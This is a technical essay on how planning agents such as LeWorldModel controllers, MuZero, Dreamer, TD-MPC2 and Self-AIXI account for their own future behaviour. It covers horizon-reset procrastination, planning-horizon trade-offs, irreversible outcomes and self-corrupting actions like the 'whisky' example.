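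An agent that knows it has a bias but slightly underestimates it gains little protection. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the true b is 2 and the agent believes it is 1.9, the worst-case cost is still exponential. If the agent instead believes it is 2.1, it incurs at most 2.1 times the lowest cost. For costly tasks, an agent is therefore much safer overestimating its future bias than underestimating it.

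People may not follow these predictions. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, had participants do a task on one of three dates. Sophisticated participants did the task significantly later than naive ones, although the theory predicts that naive people will procrastinate more.

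## Robot controllers that put off arriving at the goal

Lattimore and Hutter chose the rewards in their waiting example so that the agent would never collect. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in simulated robot controllers, on tasks not designed to produce it.

Each controller receives recent camera images and a picture of the goal, such as a T-shaped block lying where it should end up. A learned world model called LeWorldModel turns every image into a list of 192 numbers and predicts how the list will change when the robot acts. The controller measures distance to the goal by comparing a list with the goal picture's list. Each plan covers five action blocks of five robot actions each. The controllers use no tail estimate, so nothing after the fifth block affects which plan they choose.

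### A deadline that moves with each plan

A plan's score is its predicted distance from the goal at the end of block five, and arriving sooner doesn't improve the score. This works if the controller carries out all five blocks. But if it carries out one block and plans again, the new plan's deadline is one block later than the old plan's. The controller can keep planning to reach the goal in block five without ever carrying out the fifth block of any plan. Bansal and colleagues call this horizon-reset procrastination.

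The experiments used PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Each controller had 50 trials. The goal picture came from a recorded run, 25 actions after the starting point, and the controller had 50 actions to match it. One controller used the cross-entropy method, a sampling search like the one in TD-MPC2. The other, LePlanner, is a neural network that proposes a plan and revises it three times using the world model's predictions. LePlanner needs 20 predictions per plan, each covering one block of actions, while the search needs 45,000.

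| Controller | Success when replanning after every block | Success when carrying out the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy search | 34% | 90% |
| LePlanner, original training | 52% | 88% |
| LePlanner, corrected training | 94% | 88% |

Frequent replanning reduced success even though it gives a controller newer information, so Bansal and colleagues first suspected a bug and tested other explanations on the original LePlanner. Across three random seeds, the controller succeeded 42 to 64 percent of the time with frequent replanning and 86 to 90 percent without it. In a separate test using the simulator's true coordinates, the rates were 43 and 90 percent, so errors in the world model are an unlikely cause. The first block of the network's plans contained the largest movements, so the plans weren't leaving most of the movement for later.

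The predicted distances were more revealing. The original LePlanner's plans came closest to the goal at block five even when the goal was only one block away. For such a goal, Bansal and colleagues compare two plans:

| Predicted distance after block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late arrival | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Immediate arrival | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

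The two plans tie at block five, but a controller that carries out only the first block ends up six times as far from the goal with the late plan as with the other.

Bansal and colleagues ran these diagnostic tests only on the LePlanner network, not on the standard search for LeWorldModel. That search also scores a plan by its endpoint, so the same explanation probably applies to the search's drop from 90 to 34 percent.

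The controller is naive in the same way as the waiting agent. It scores each plan as if its later selves will carry out blocks two to five, which makes delay look harmless. The stored goal and the network stay the same, and only the deadline for the next plan changes. That deadline moves whatever the robot does, so this isn't self-corruption.

### Why more time didn't help

When Bansal and colleagues limited the original LePlanner to 50 actions, it succeeded in 50 percent of trials. It succeeded in 48 percent with a limit of 100 and 50 percent with a limit of 200. A controller that was merely slow would have succeeded more often with more time.

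They explain this by fitting a simple formula to the distance D(n) at successive replans:

D(n+1) = c·D(n) + b

Here c is the fraction of the distance that remains after one block, and b is a constant amount added each time. The distance stops changing when D = cD + b, which gives D = b/(1 − c). The original controller had c = 0.579 and b = 0.041, so it settles at 0.041/0.421, or about 0.097. The corrected one had c = 0.392 and b = 0.024, so it settles at 0.024/0.608, or about 0.039. Starting both from a distance of 0.491 gives:

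| Blocks carried out | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.044 |
| 10 (50 actions) | 0.099 | 0.040 |
| 40 (200 actions) | 0.097 | 0.039 |

The original controller has almost stopped making progress by the end of a normal trial, so 150 more actions gain it only 0.002.

Slow progress alone wouldn't produce this stall. If b were zero, the original controller would get within 0.002 of the goal after ten blocks. Bansal and colleagues don't explain b separately, but b fell by about 40 percent when they changed the training score, so at least part of it seems to come from the deadline. The late plan in the earlier table fits this explanation, because carrying out only its first block leaves a distance of 0.090, close to where the original controller stalls.

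The formula describes an average, and about half of the original controller's trials succeeded. Its distances are differences between lists of numbers, while success on PushT means getting the block within 20 pixels of its target and close to the right angle. Bansal and colleagues infer from the success rates that 0.097 is too far away, but they didn't measure how the formula's distances correspond to the block's position and angle.

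### Rewarding arrival as soon as it is possible

The correction changes only how the network learns. Each training example starts at a moment in a recorded run and uses an image from one to five blocks later in the same run as the goal. If the goal image is q blocks ahead, the robot can evidently reach it in q blocks. The original training penalised distance from the goal at block five, whatever q was. The new arrival-and-hold objective penalises the distance at block q, plus half the average distance over the blocks after it.

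For the goal one block away, the late plan now has a penalty of 0.090 + 0.5 × 0.031 = 0.106, and the immediate one 0.015 + 0.5 × 0.014 = 0.022. The network does not receive q as an input, so during a trial it has to estimate from the images how soon it can arrive. With this training, its plans came closest to the goal at block q.

Bansal and colleagues then tested which part of the change mattered. Three different weights for the holding part all solved the problem, with no detectable difference between them, so the team credits the whole improvement to moving the deadline from block five to block q. The holding part reduced the robot's drift after arriving, but that drift had been too small to cause failures. When they removed the original training's term for the path to the goal and scored only the endpoint, success with frequent replanning fell to 18 percent, which supports their explanation.

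Another remedy is to keep the deadline fixed. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* contrasts a receding horizon with a shrinking one, where each new plan is one step shorter than the last and ends at the same moment. This avoids resetting the deadline but, like a fixed lifetime, it requires someone to know the end time. Carrying out the whole plan also preserves the deadline, but the controller then takes 25 actions without any correction.

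Bansal and colleagues treat differences below about eight percentage points as noise in tests of 50 trials, and the improvement from 52 to 94 percent is far larger. But they diagnosed the problem on PushT alone and tested the corrected controller on only four tasks, all simulated. On one task, moving a cube with a robot arm, the controller still did better when it carried out whole plans, with 92 percent against 82. The paper's headline figure for PushT, 98 percent, is the best of eleven draws of test trials, which averaged 94.5 percent.

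Success rates for this family of models also depend heavily on the test. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, ran the published LeWorldModel on a simple navigation task and changed only how the goals were constructed. Success on the same 50 episodes fell from 84 to 8 percent. Comparisons between controllers tested on the same starts and goals, as in the PushT table, are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

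### How far ahead to plan

Designers keep plans short to save computation and to limit the build-up of prediction errors. In one PushT example from Bansal and colleagues, the world model's error grew from 0.009 after the first block to 0.074 after the fifth. The first block is the most reliable part of a plan, so designers have a good reason to carry out only that block and then replan, but replanning also resets the deadline.

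Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, measured the effect of plan length with a modified version of LeWorldModel on a cube-moving task:

| Blocks in the plan | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66% | 78% | 74% | 68% | 60% |

They attribute the low success at three blocks to not seeing far enough, and the decline after five to accumulating prediction errors. But the goal was 25 actions, or five blocks, from the start, and each trial ended after ten blocks. Plans of 15 or 20 blocks extended past the end of the trial, so a plan could score well even if it reached the goal too late. The score also gave some weight to the closest and average distances along the way, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When Liu and colleagues scored only the endpoint of five-block plans, success fell from 78 to 62 percent. The decline at longer horizons may therefore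 come from both prediction errors and a deadline set too late, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

Other models show a similar peak. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a "foresight–accuracy trade-off", and its best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 9 to 86 percent lower than at the model's usual six steps, and planning took three to five times as long.

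But a short horizon can do more damage than a flawed model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) let a robot arm plan with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome perfectly. With five-step plans, success fell from 92 to 41 percent when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. Success with a learned model was 40 percent at twenty steps, so perfect prediction added only one percentage point. The planner preferred whatever brought the arm closer to the target within five steps, but some tasks need a detour first. On complete tasks, extending the learned model's plans from five steps to thirty raised success from 30 to 47 percent with the same amount of computation.

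These results are consistent with the best horizon being about as long as the distance to the goal. Liu and colleagues' success rate peaked at exactly that length, and Alrasheed and colleagues' planner failed when its plans were shorter. A designer who doesn't know the distance has to guess, and how much a low guess hurts performance depends on the surroundings. In *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026), a robot that planned one push ahead did best in four ordinary scenes. In a scene designed to mislead it, planning all the way to the goal raised success from 30 to 69 percent, because the robot could reject an attractive route before reaching a place where pushing was difficult.

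### A danger that the model averages away

A longer plan can reveal a danger only if the world model predicts it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) proves that some planners can't detect an irreversible loss no matter how they search. Models such as LeWorldModel learn by minimising squared error, so when an action has two possible outcomes, they predict roughly the average of the two.

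In their example, a robot can reach its goal in 10 blocks by crossing ice, or in 20 by going around. Half the time the ice breaks, and the robot is stuck until the trial ends at block 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 blocks on average, so the detour is better. But the model predicts a single state, somewhere between having crossed and having fallen, so the plan doesn't include a fall.

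The proof uses a second world in which crossing always leads safely to that in-between state and the robot reaches the goal in 10 blocks. The average prediction is the same in both worlds, so a planner that knows only the average must make the same first choice in both. If it crosses, it loses 10 blocks on average in the dangerous world, and if it takes the detour, it loses 10 in the safe one. In general, if crossing takes T blocks, the trial lasts L and the probability of falling is p, the planner's losses in the two worlds add up to at least p(L − T)/2, rounded down. More search or a longer horizon doesn't change this. Replanning doesn't help either, because the robot learns which world it is in only after it has committed.

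Chowdhury and colleagues' own planner samples several possible futures for each plan. On four tasks with irreversible dangers, it succeeded in 70 percent of trials when it sampled one future per plan and 91 percent when it sampled eight. Giving the one-future version about 20 times as many candidate plans helped on only one task.

Their planner also needs a suitable tail estimate, here the time still needed to reach the goal after the plan ends. Many distance measures are symmetric, so getting out of a hole counts as no harder than falling in. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that with such a measure, a fall can add at most three times the plan's length to the plan's score. For a five-block plan, that is 15 blocks, even if the robot is stuck for thousands. Their own estimate can be much larger for getting out than for falling in. In a simpler version of the planner, replacing it with a symmetric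 estimate lowered the success rate from 89 to 61 percent.

In two of their tasks, the robot's arm can break permanently if it passes over a hazardous patch. On one of these, their planner succeeded in 91 percent of trials, against 57 percent for LeWorldModel's usual planner. Their planner could do this because the training data included arms that had broken and never recovered.

A planner that recognises the danger can still fail if its horizon is short. In another task, the robot must push a block past a pit, and the safe route first leads away from the goal. The planner looks only five blocks ahead and rarely completes the detour. It succeeded in 13.5 percent of trials, compared with 37.5 percent for LeWorldModel's usual planner, which pushed the block straight across.

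## MuZero: what a learned world model leaves out about the agent

Chowdhury and colleagues' robot could avoid breaking its arm because its world model had learned from arms that broke. MuZero, a planner from the AI company DeepMind, learns a world model that has to predict only the rewards, the value of each position and the agent's likely next action. The model doesn't have to predict what the agent will observe, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect those three predictions, including, in some circumstances, the agent's own condition.

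### How MuZero plans

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program that learned three board games and 57 Atari games without knowing their rules. It uses three functions, all learned by neural networks. The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives its value and a policy, which assigns a probability to each action.

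To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures from the current hidden state. Each simulation follows a branch to its end, adds one new hidden state there, and uses that state's predicted value in place of everything that would follow. It then updates the average value of every action along the branch. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and favours the moves it tried in the most simulations.

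At each point in the tree, the search picks the action with the highest score, which is roughly

Q + 1.25 · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the action's average value so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is the probability the policy gives it. N is the number of earlier simulations that chose any action at this point, and n is the number that chose this action. Suppose 49 simulations have all chosen an action with P = 0.99 and Q = 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.67. An untried action with P = 0.01 starts with Q = 0 and scores 0.09, so the search chooses the first action again. A small search therefore seldom examines actions the agent rarely takes.

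To train, MuZero takes a segment of its recorded play and runs the model five steps forward using the actions it took. It adjusts the networks so that the predicted rewards match the ones it received and the predicted policy matches the policy its search produced. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the next n real rewards plus the search's estimate of what came after them.

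The value at the end of a branch therefore estimates how well an agent will do if it keeps searching before every move, as MuZero does. TD-MPC2's tail estimate is for its actor acting alone, which never happens. But MuZero's estimate is learned from recorded games, so it reflects the agent that played them, and in board games the records go back a million games.

### What the model is allowed to ignore

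*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm 2020) gives a general account of models like MuZero's. The Bellman update for a policy takes any estimate v of future value and computes, for each situation, the expected reward of the policy's next action plus γ times v for the situation that follows. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and estimates, if it gives the same updates, even if it is wrong about everything else.

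In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relax this further by requiring only that every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment. They show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training pushes its model towards this property.

They also prove that if each state has two parts, x and y, and y doesn't affect the value of any policy in the set, a model can give y any behaviour and still be properly value equivalent. In their example, y is the background of an image, but it could also be the agent's own condition. If a robot's left camera fails and the robot never needed it, the model need not record the failure.

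The result doesn't justify ignoring damage that lowers reward, because y then affects the value. But if the agent has never been impaired, no recorded step contradicts a model that makes the same predictions for an impaired agent as for a healthy one. So a change in the agent is sure to influence the model only if it happened during training and affected the rewards.

Grimm and colleagues prove that planning with a model finds the best policy if the model gives the right value to every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. The guarantee can fail if the model is wrong about even one of these. A model that is right about all of them can still be wrong about a policy that acts at random, as an agent that has just drunk the whisky does. In their three-state example, the model mispredicts a move that matters only to an agent that sometimes goes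 one way from the middle state and sometimes the other.

### Testing the model on other policies

MuZero learns its model from the policies it has followed, but an agent that changes itself will follow a different one. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how well the model copes with unfamiliar policies. They trained 80 agents on three tasks with no randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence earned.

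| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Furthest prediction in the main tests | 10 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
| Search without the learned policy or value | Works partly | Fails | Fails |
| Search guided by the policy, compared with the policy alone | Better | Better | No better |

For the agent's own behaviour, the model's predictions were almost exact one or a few steps ahead and became less accurate further ahead. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern held on all three tasks and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents had become more predictable and so produced less varied data.

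Another test used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the model predicted only five steps ahead. When He and colleagues extended the predictions to 50 steps, the errors grew much larger and the pattern remained.

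To find out how much this matters for planning, He and colleagues removed the learned policy from the search, so that it treated all actions alike, and replaced the learned value with random play inside the model (bottom rows of the table). The same unguided search did far better with a perfect model than with the learned one. In Cart Pole, the model's prediction errors on the futures examined were smaller when the policy guided the search, so the policy keeps the search close to behaviour the model predicts more accurately.

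This guidance accidentally gives some protection against self-corrupting actions, since the search seldom considers actions the agent has rarely taken. It doesn't protect against plans in which the first step is ordinary and only the agent's later behaviour is new. Because He and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction, their results don't show whether the model would make an unfamiliar later self look better or worse than it is. There is reason to expect it to look better in the plans an agent selects. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that a planner searches for high predicted returns and so tends to find the places where its model is too optimistic.

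### Dreamer and TD-MPC2

The Dreamer agents imagine future steps during training and then act without any search. A policy network acts inside the world model, and a second network, the critic, estimates the value of what lies beyond the imagined steps. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, which imagines 15 steps with γ = 0.997, so if rewards are constant, about 96 percent of the total value comes from the critic's estimate. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play and obtained a diamond, a task of more than 20,000 actions, in 0.7 percent of hour-long episodes. It uses the same γ, and its world model uses the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, as context. In both versions, the critic learns the value of the policy acting in the imagined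 steps, as Sarsa does with real steps. If the world model simulated an impairment and its effects, the critic's estimates would include them. But the same policy acts at every imagined step, so no imagined action can replace it.

TD-MPC2 searches while acting, and its window is the shortest of the three. *TD-MPC2* sets H = 3 for every task, including ones that last 500 decisions. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TD-MPC2's successor, Newt, which trains one world model on hundreds of tasks and takes instructions in language. Boyalakuntla and colleagues keep the three-step horizon but train their value networks on up to three real rewards before relying on the estimate. Those rewards come from actions the planner chose, so the estimate no longer reflects only the actor's behavior. In the whisky and gold world, the same change to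 Rainbow made it avoid the whisky. Boyalakuntla and colleagues also list several recent variants that narrow the gap between actor and planner by training the actor to imitate the planner.

### A policy that keeps changing

All three planners estimate the distant future from the behaviour of a present or recent policy. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a learning agent's policy can change much faster than its designers think. They studied two Atari agents that learn action values, DoubleDQN and R2D2. A single update of the network changed the highest-rated action in about 9 percent of states for DoubleDQN and 6 percent for R2D2. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 percent of states, the median answer was 1,000.

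The changes continue after the agent has stopped improving. In Pong, where the agent's play was arguably optimal, an update still changed the preferred action in about 5 percent of states. Over ten million updates, an agent like this changes its preferred action about a million times in each state. DoubleDQN takes its tail estimates from an older copy of its network, which it replaces every 120,000 frames. It updates once every 16 frames, so that copy can be 7,500 updates out of date.

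Neither keeping the training data fixed nor replacing the bootstrapped targets with real returns stopped the churn. It fell sharply when Schaul and colleagues replaced the deep network with a linear one, so they think the most likely cause is deep learning with noisy updates. Each update uses a small batch of examples but also changes the network's outputs for states outside the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) argues that these changes in values and in policies each cause more of the other.

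Because of churn, the agent will not keep acting exactly as it does now, but the loss in reward may be small. Many of the switches could be between actions of nearly equal value, and Schaul and colleagues found that churn often helps by making the agent try different things. In several games, the agent didn't need deliberate random actions as long as the churn remained. Churn also affects the agent's future whichever action it takes, so much of the resulting error may cancel when a planner compares two options. Neither of the two agents has a world model, so these results don't show how fast MuZero's policy changes.

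### When the impairment is visible

In principle, the hidden state of a planner like MuZero can represent the agent's condition, as long as the observations reveal it and it helps to predict reward. In chess, a game can be drawn because of earlier moves that the current board doesn't show, so Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the network the last 100 positions to let it predict draws. In Atari, they added the last 32 actions to the input because an action doesn't always have a visible effect. After 32 more actions, that input would contain no record of a lasting impairment that left no trace on the screen.

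Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments with broken arms are the clearest evidence that a world model can learn about damage to the agent. *TD-MPC2* adds a different kind of evidence. Its largest model controls many different simulated bodies across 80 tasks, using a learned code of 96 numbers for each task. The actor and the predictions of movement, reward and value all use this code, so one network can learn that the same command has different effects in different bodies. But the code stays fixed while the agent plans, and the model never predicts that an action will change it. For a new task, the researchers started from the code of a hand-picked similar task.

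Even full information about an impairment may not be enough, because the search can fail to use what the value estimate has learned. In the corridor from the whisky example, suppose a planner has learned from both drunk and sober episodes, can see whether it is drunk, and has correct value estimates for both conditions. Suppose also that it records executed actions, so its dynamics function, like Q-learning, learns nothing about the stumbling. Inside the search tree, the planner picks the best action at every step, as if it could choose its steps while drunk. The correct value estimate applies only after the last searched step.

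| Steps searched after the choice | Drinking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9 | 44.1 |
| 5 | 37.9 | 44.7 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 45.0 |
| 9 | 47.4 | 45.1 |
| 10 | 50.2 | 45.2 |

With no search, the planner has the true values and abstains. Each step of search replaces part of a correct estimate with a false assumption, and with nine or more steps, the planner drinks. Truncating the search helps here because the tail contains the accurate prediction of the later self and the window doesn't. In the 20-step illustration, the reverse was true. MuZero's actual search averages over many branches, so its figures would differ, but the error would be in the same direction.

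Recording proposed actions would help here, as it does for Q-learning. But the original MuZero could represent the stumbling only roughly, because it predicts a single next state for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left modeling random outcomes to later work, and Stochastic MuZero has since added it.

None of these experiments tests MuZero, Dreamer or TD-MPC2 on an action that corrupts the agent itself, as drinking the whisky does. He and colleagues varied the policy, but none of their agents' actions could impair the agents themselves. A broken arm changes what a robot's body can do but leaves its rule for choosing actions intact. A direct test would train each planner on whisky and gold, with the drunkenness visible or hidden and with drunken episodes included in the data or left out. Varying the search depth would also show whether a longer search does more harm, as the corridor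 figures suggest.

Even then, the training data would have to be chosen carefully. Half of Dreamer 4's training examples are stretches of play that accomplish one of its tasks. Hafner and colleagues keep these out of the world model's training because a model that learned from them would predict success too readily. For the same reason, a model trained on recordings of competent agents could overestimate how well impaired ones would do. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

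Recent designs differ on whether the policy belongs in the world model. Dreamer 4 keeps them separate, so the policy can use everything in the model, but the policy and the task affect the model's predictions only through the actions taken. Hafner and colleagues consider this crucial, because a model with access to the agent's aim might mistakenly treat that aim as a cause of what happens next. World action models instead predict future video and the robot's actions together. DreamZero, a 2026 example built on a pretrained video generator, has no clean division between the model and the policy.

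A world action model predicts its own next actions, which MuZero's dynamics function takes as input. That brings the model closer to predicting a later self, but the actions it predicts are those that fit the behaviour in its training data. It would still need examples of an agent whose behaviour changed because of something the agent did. The Shanghai team adds that combining world prediction with action prediction makes it harder to tell whether a failure came from a wrong prediction about the world or a bad choice of action.

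## Self-AIXI: an agent that predicts its own later choices

MuZero's value estimates contain an implicit forecast of how it will choose later. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) make that forecast explicit in an idealised agent called Self-AIXI, and ask how much planning such predictions can replace.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" compares Self-AIXI with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior probability and updates them by Bayes' rule as it observes. To choose an action, it searches all possible futures and assumes that it will choose optimally in each of them. No computer could carry out this search. The assumption of optimal future choices is also wrong for an agent that whisky can impair. In the corridor from the whisky example, AIXI would drink, as Q-learning does, if its record showed executed actions instead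 of proposed ones.

### A forecast in place of a search

Self-AIXI has the same kind of beliefs about its environment and adds beliefs about itself. It considers a class of policies, any of which might describe its own behaviour, and gives each one a weight ω. Its forecast of its next action after a history h is a weighted average:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that policy π takes action a. After acting, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by π(a | h)/ζ(a | h), so a policy gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than ζ did and loses weight if it gave the action a lower one.

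The value of an action combines both sets of beliefs:

Q(h, a) = Σ Σ ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · Q(h, a; π, ν)

The weight of environment ν is w(ν | h), and Q(h, a; π, ν) is the discounted reward the agent expects in ν if it takes action a now and follows π from then on. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest total.

It therefore optimises a single step and leaves all later steps to the forecast. If the forecast is right, this is realistic valuation.

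Optimising one step can be enough because the agent's forecast of its own actions improves too. The agent chooses an action that it estimates to be at least as good as the average over the actions it predicted it might take. That action then enters the history, and the agent learns to expect such improvements from itself. Meulemans and colleagues explain that once the agent predicts that it will optimise one step, optimising another step on top of that amounts to planning two steps, and so on. In small experiments by Catt and colleagues, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

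### What the convergence proof needs

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero as the history grows, if both values are calculated using the same beliefs about the environment. The proof assumes that the agent's class of environments includes the true one, that its class of policies includes its own, and that the agent is "sensible off-policy".

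This last condition concerns the agent's shortfall, which is how much more the best possible policy would earn from a given point on. Some available action leads to the largest shortfall. On average, that shortfall may be at most 1 + α times the one that follows the agent's usual behaviour, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. If changing a single action would gain the agent less than β on average, its shortfall stays below

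β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 when α = 0 and 0.18 when α = 0.05, and it grows without bound as α approaches 0.11. As the agent predicts itself more accurately, β shrinks toward zero and so does the shortfall.

Self-corrupting actions break this condition. In the corridor, an agent that never slipped would get 45.2 from the gold. The real agent falls 1.1 short of that after abstaining and 21.3 short after drinking, a gap about 19 times as large. With γ = 0.99, the condition allows a factor of only about 1.01. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that regularly comes across whisky, although that agent has the most to gain from predicting itself.

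Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues report that the condition fails for a related agent whose beliefs cover every computable possibility and favour simple ones, which is the most important case for the theory.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove the need for the condition by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability τ. They prove that the agent's shortfall eventually stays below a limit that depends on τ, provided its hypotheses include the truth about its environment and itself. Random actions help because they test the forecast on behaviour the agent would otherwise avoid. With two actions and τ = 0.2, each action has a probability of at least 0.1, so any particular sequence of three has a probability of at least 0.001.

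But random actions can include drinking the whisky. The guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect the world. An agent could therefore lose its ability to act while exploring and still satisfy the theorem.

The requirement that the agent's own policy be in its class is also hard to meet. Adding the policy to the class changes the forecast, which can change the agent's choices, so the added policy may no longer be the agent's own. Catt and colleagues assumed a suitable class without constructing one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs one using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The paper also compares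 Self-AIXI to humans, who plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

### Two policies and a flask

A policy can depend on the whole history, so the agent's forecast can include a change in its own disposition. Suppose an agent in the corridor considers only two policies. Under the steady policy, the agent steps forwards 90 percent of the time, whether or not it has drunk the whisky. Under the lapsing policy, it does the same while sober, but only 55 percent of the time after drinking. The agent is equally likely to drink under either policy.

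Abstaining is worth 44.1 under either policy. Drinking is worth 5 + 44.1 = 49.1 if the agent stays steady and 28.9 if it lapses. If the lapsing policy has weight p, drinking is worth 49.1 − 20.2p, so the agent abstains only if p is above about 0.25.

| Weight on the lapsing policy | Drinking | Abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.1 | 44.1 | Drinks |
| 0.10 | 47.1 | 44.1 | Drinks |
| 0.30 | 43.0 | 44.1 | Abstains |
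| 0.95 | 29.9 | 44.1 | Abstains |

Suppose whisky really does make the agent lapse, and the lapsing policy starts with a weight of 0.10. A million sober steps leave that weight unchanged, because both policies predict sober behaviour equally well. The agent gets evidence only after it drinks. Each step forwards then multiplies the odds of the lapsing policy by 0.55/0.9, and each step backwards by 0.45/0.1. After five of each, the policy's weight is about 0.95. If the agent recovers and finds another flask, it will abstain, but if the damage is permanent, it has learned too late to avoid it. An agent that gave the lapsing policy zero weight would never learn, because a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

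A larger class of policies makes zero weights less likely, but the first decision still depends on the prior. Catt and colleagues recommend a prior that favours simple hypotheses. In a common version, each extra bit in a policy's shortest description halves its weight. The lapsing policy is the steady one plus an exception. If the exception takes one bit to describe, the lapsing policy gets a weight of 1/3 and the agent abstains. If it takes two bits, the weight is 1/5 and the agent drinks. Realistic exceptions would take many more bits, so this prior tends to make an unfamiliar self-corrupting action look safe.

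The opposite mistake can last even longer. If the agent is steady but gives the lapsing policy a weight of 0.30, it passes up 5 points at every flask and never learns that it could have had them. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic. They prove that any deterministic policy, however bad, is optimal under some beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its habits would be catastrophic.

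A forecast can also describe the wrong agent. AIQI, the main agent in Kim and Lee's paper, has no world model and learns to predict its own future reward directly. If it learns from the history of a different policy, it chooses the action that would be best if that policy took over afterward. A chess beginner trained this way on a grandmaster's games could enter positions that only a grandmaster can handle.

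### Agents that predict a whole universe

Self-AIXI learns about its environment only from its observations and about itself only from its actions. If it sees another agent drink and start to stagger, its weight on the lapsing policy stays at 0.10. It is still a dualistic agent, although it has a model of itself.

The hypotheses of Meulemans and colleagues' agents describe whole universes, so an agent can treat its actions as evidence about the environment and its observations as evidence about itself. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.10 to a universe where whisky impairs both it and its neighbour, and 0.90 to one where whisky impairs neither. If the neighbour drinks and then takes five steps forwards and five backwards, the weight on impairment rises to 0.95, and the agent abstains even though it has never been drunk. Meulemans and colleagues show that a prior favouring simple universes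 links an agent to others like it, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

These agents also treat an action they are considering as evidence about themselves. Suppose the lapsing policy has a weight of 0.20 and drinks 90 percent of the time, while the steady policy drinks 10 percent of the time. Self-AIXI's formula uses the weights from before the action, so drinking is worth 45.1 and the agent drinks. An agent that updates on the action first would reason that if it drinks, it probably follows the lapsing policy. This raises that policy's weight to 0.69 and lowers the value of drinking to 35.1, so the agent abstains.

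Like Self-AIXI, the simplest of these agents optimises one step and then relies on its forecast of its later choices. Meulemans and colleagues also define versions that optimise each of the next k steps before relying on the forecast. If k grows over time, their convergence proof no longer needs the sensible off-policy condition. Increasing k works for an agent that always carries out its own choices, but in the corridor, a large k would repeat the MuZero-style search's mistake of assuming that the agent walks perfectly even after drinking whisky. The version that plans over an infinite horizon ignores its model of itself.

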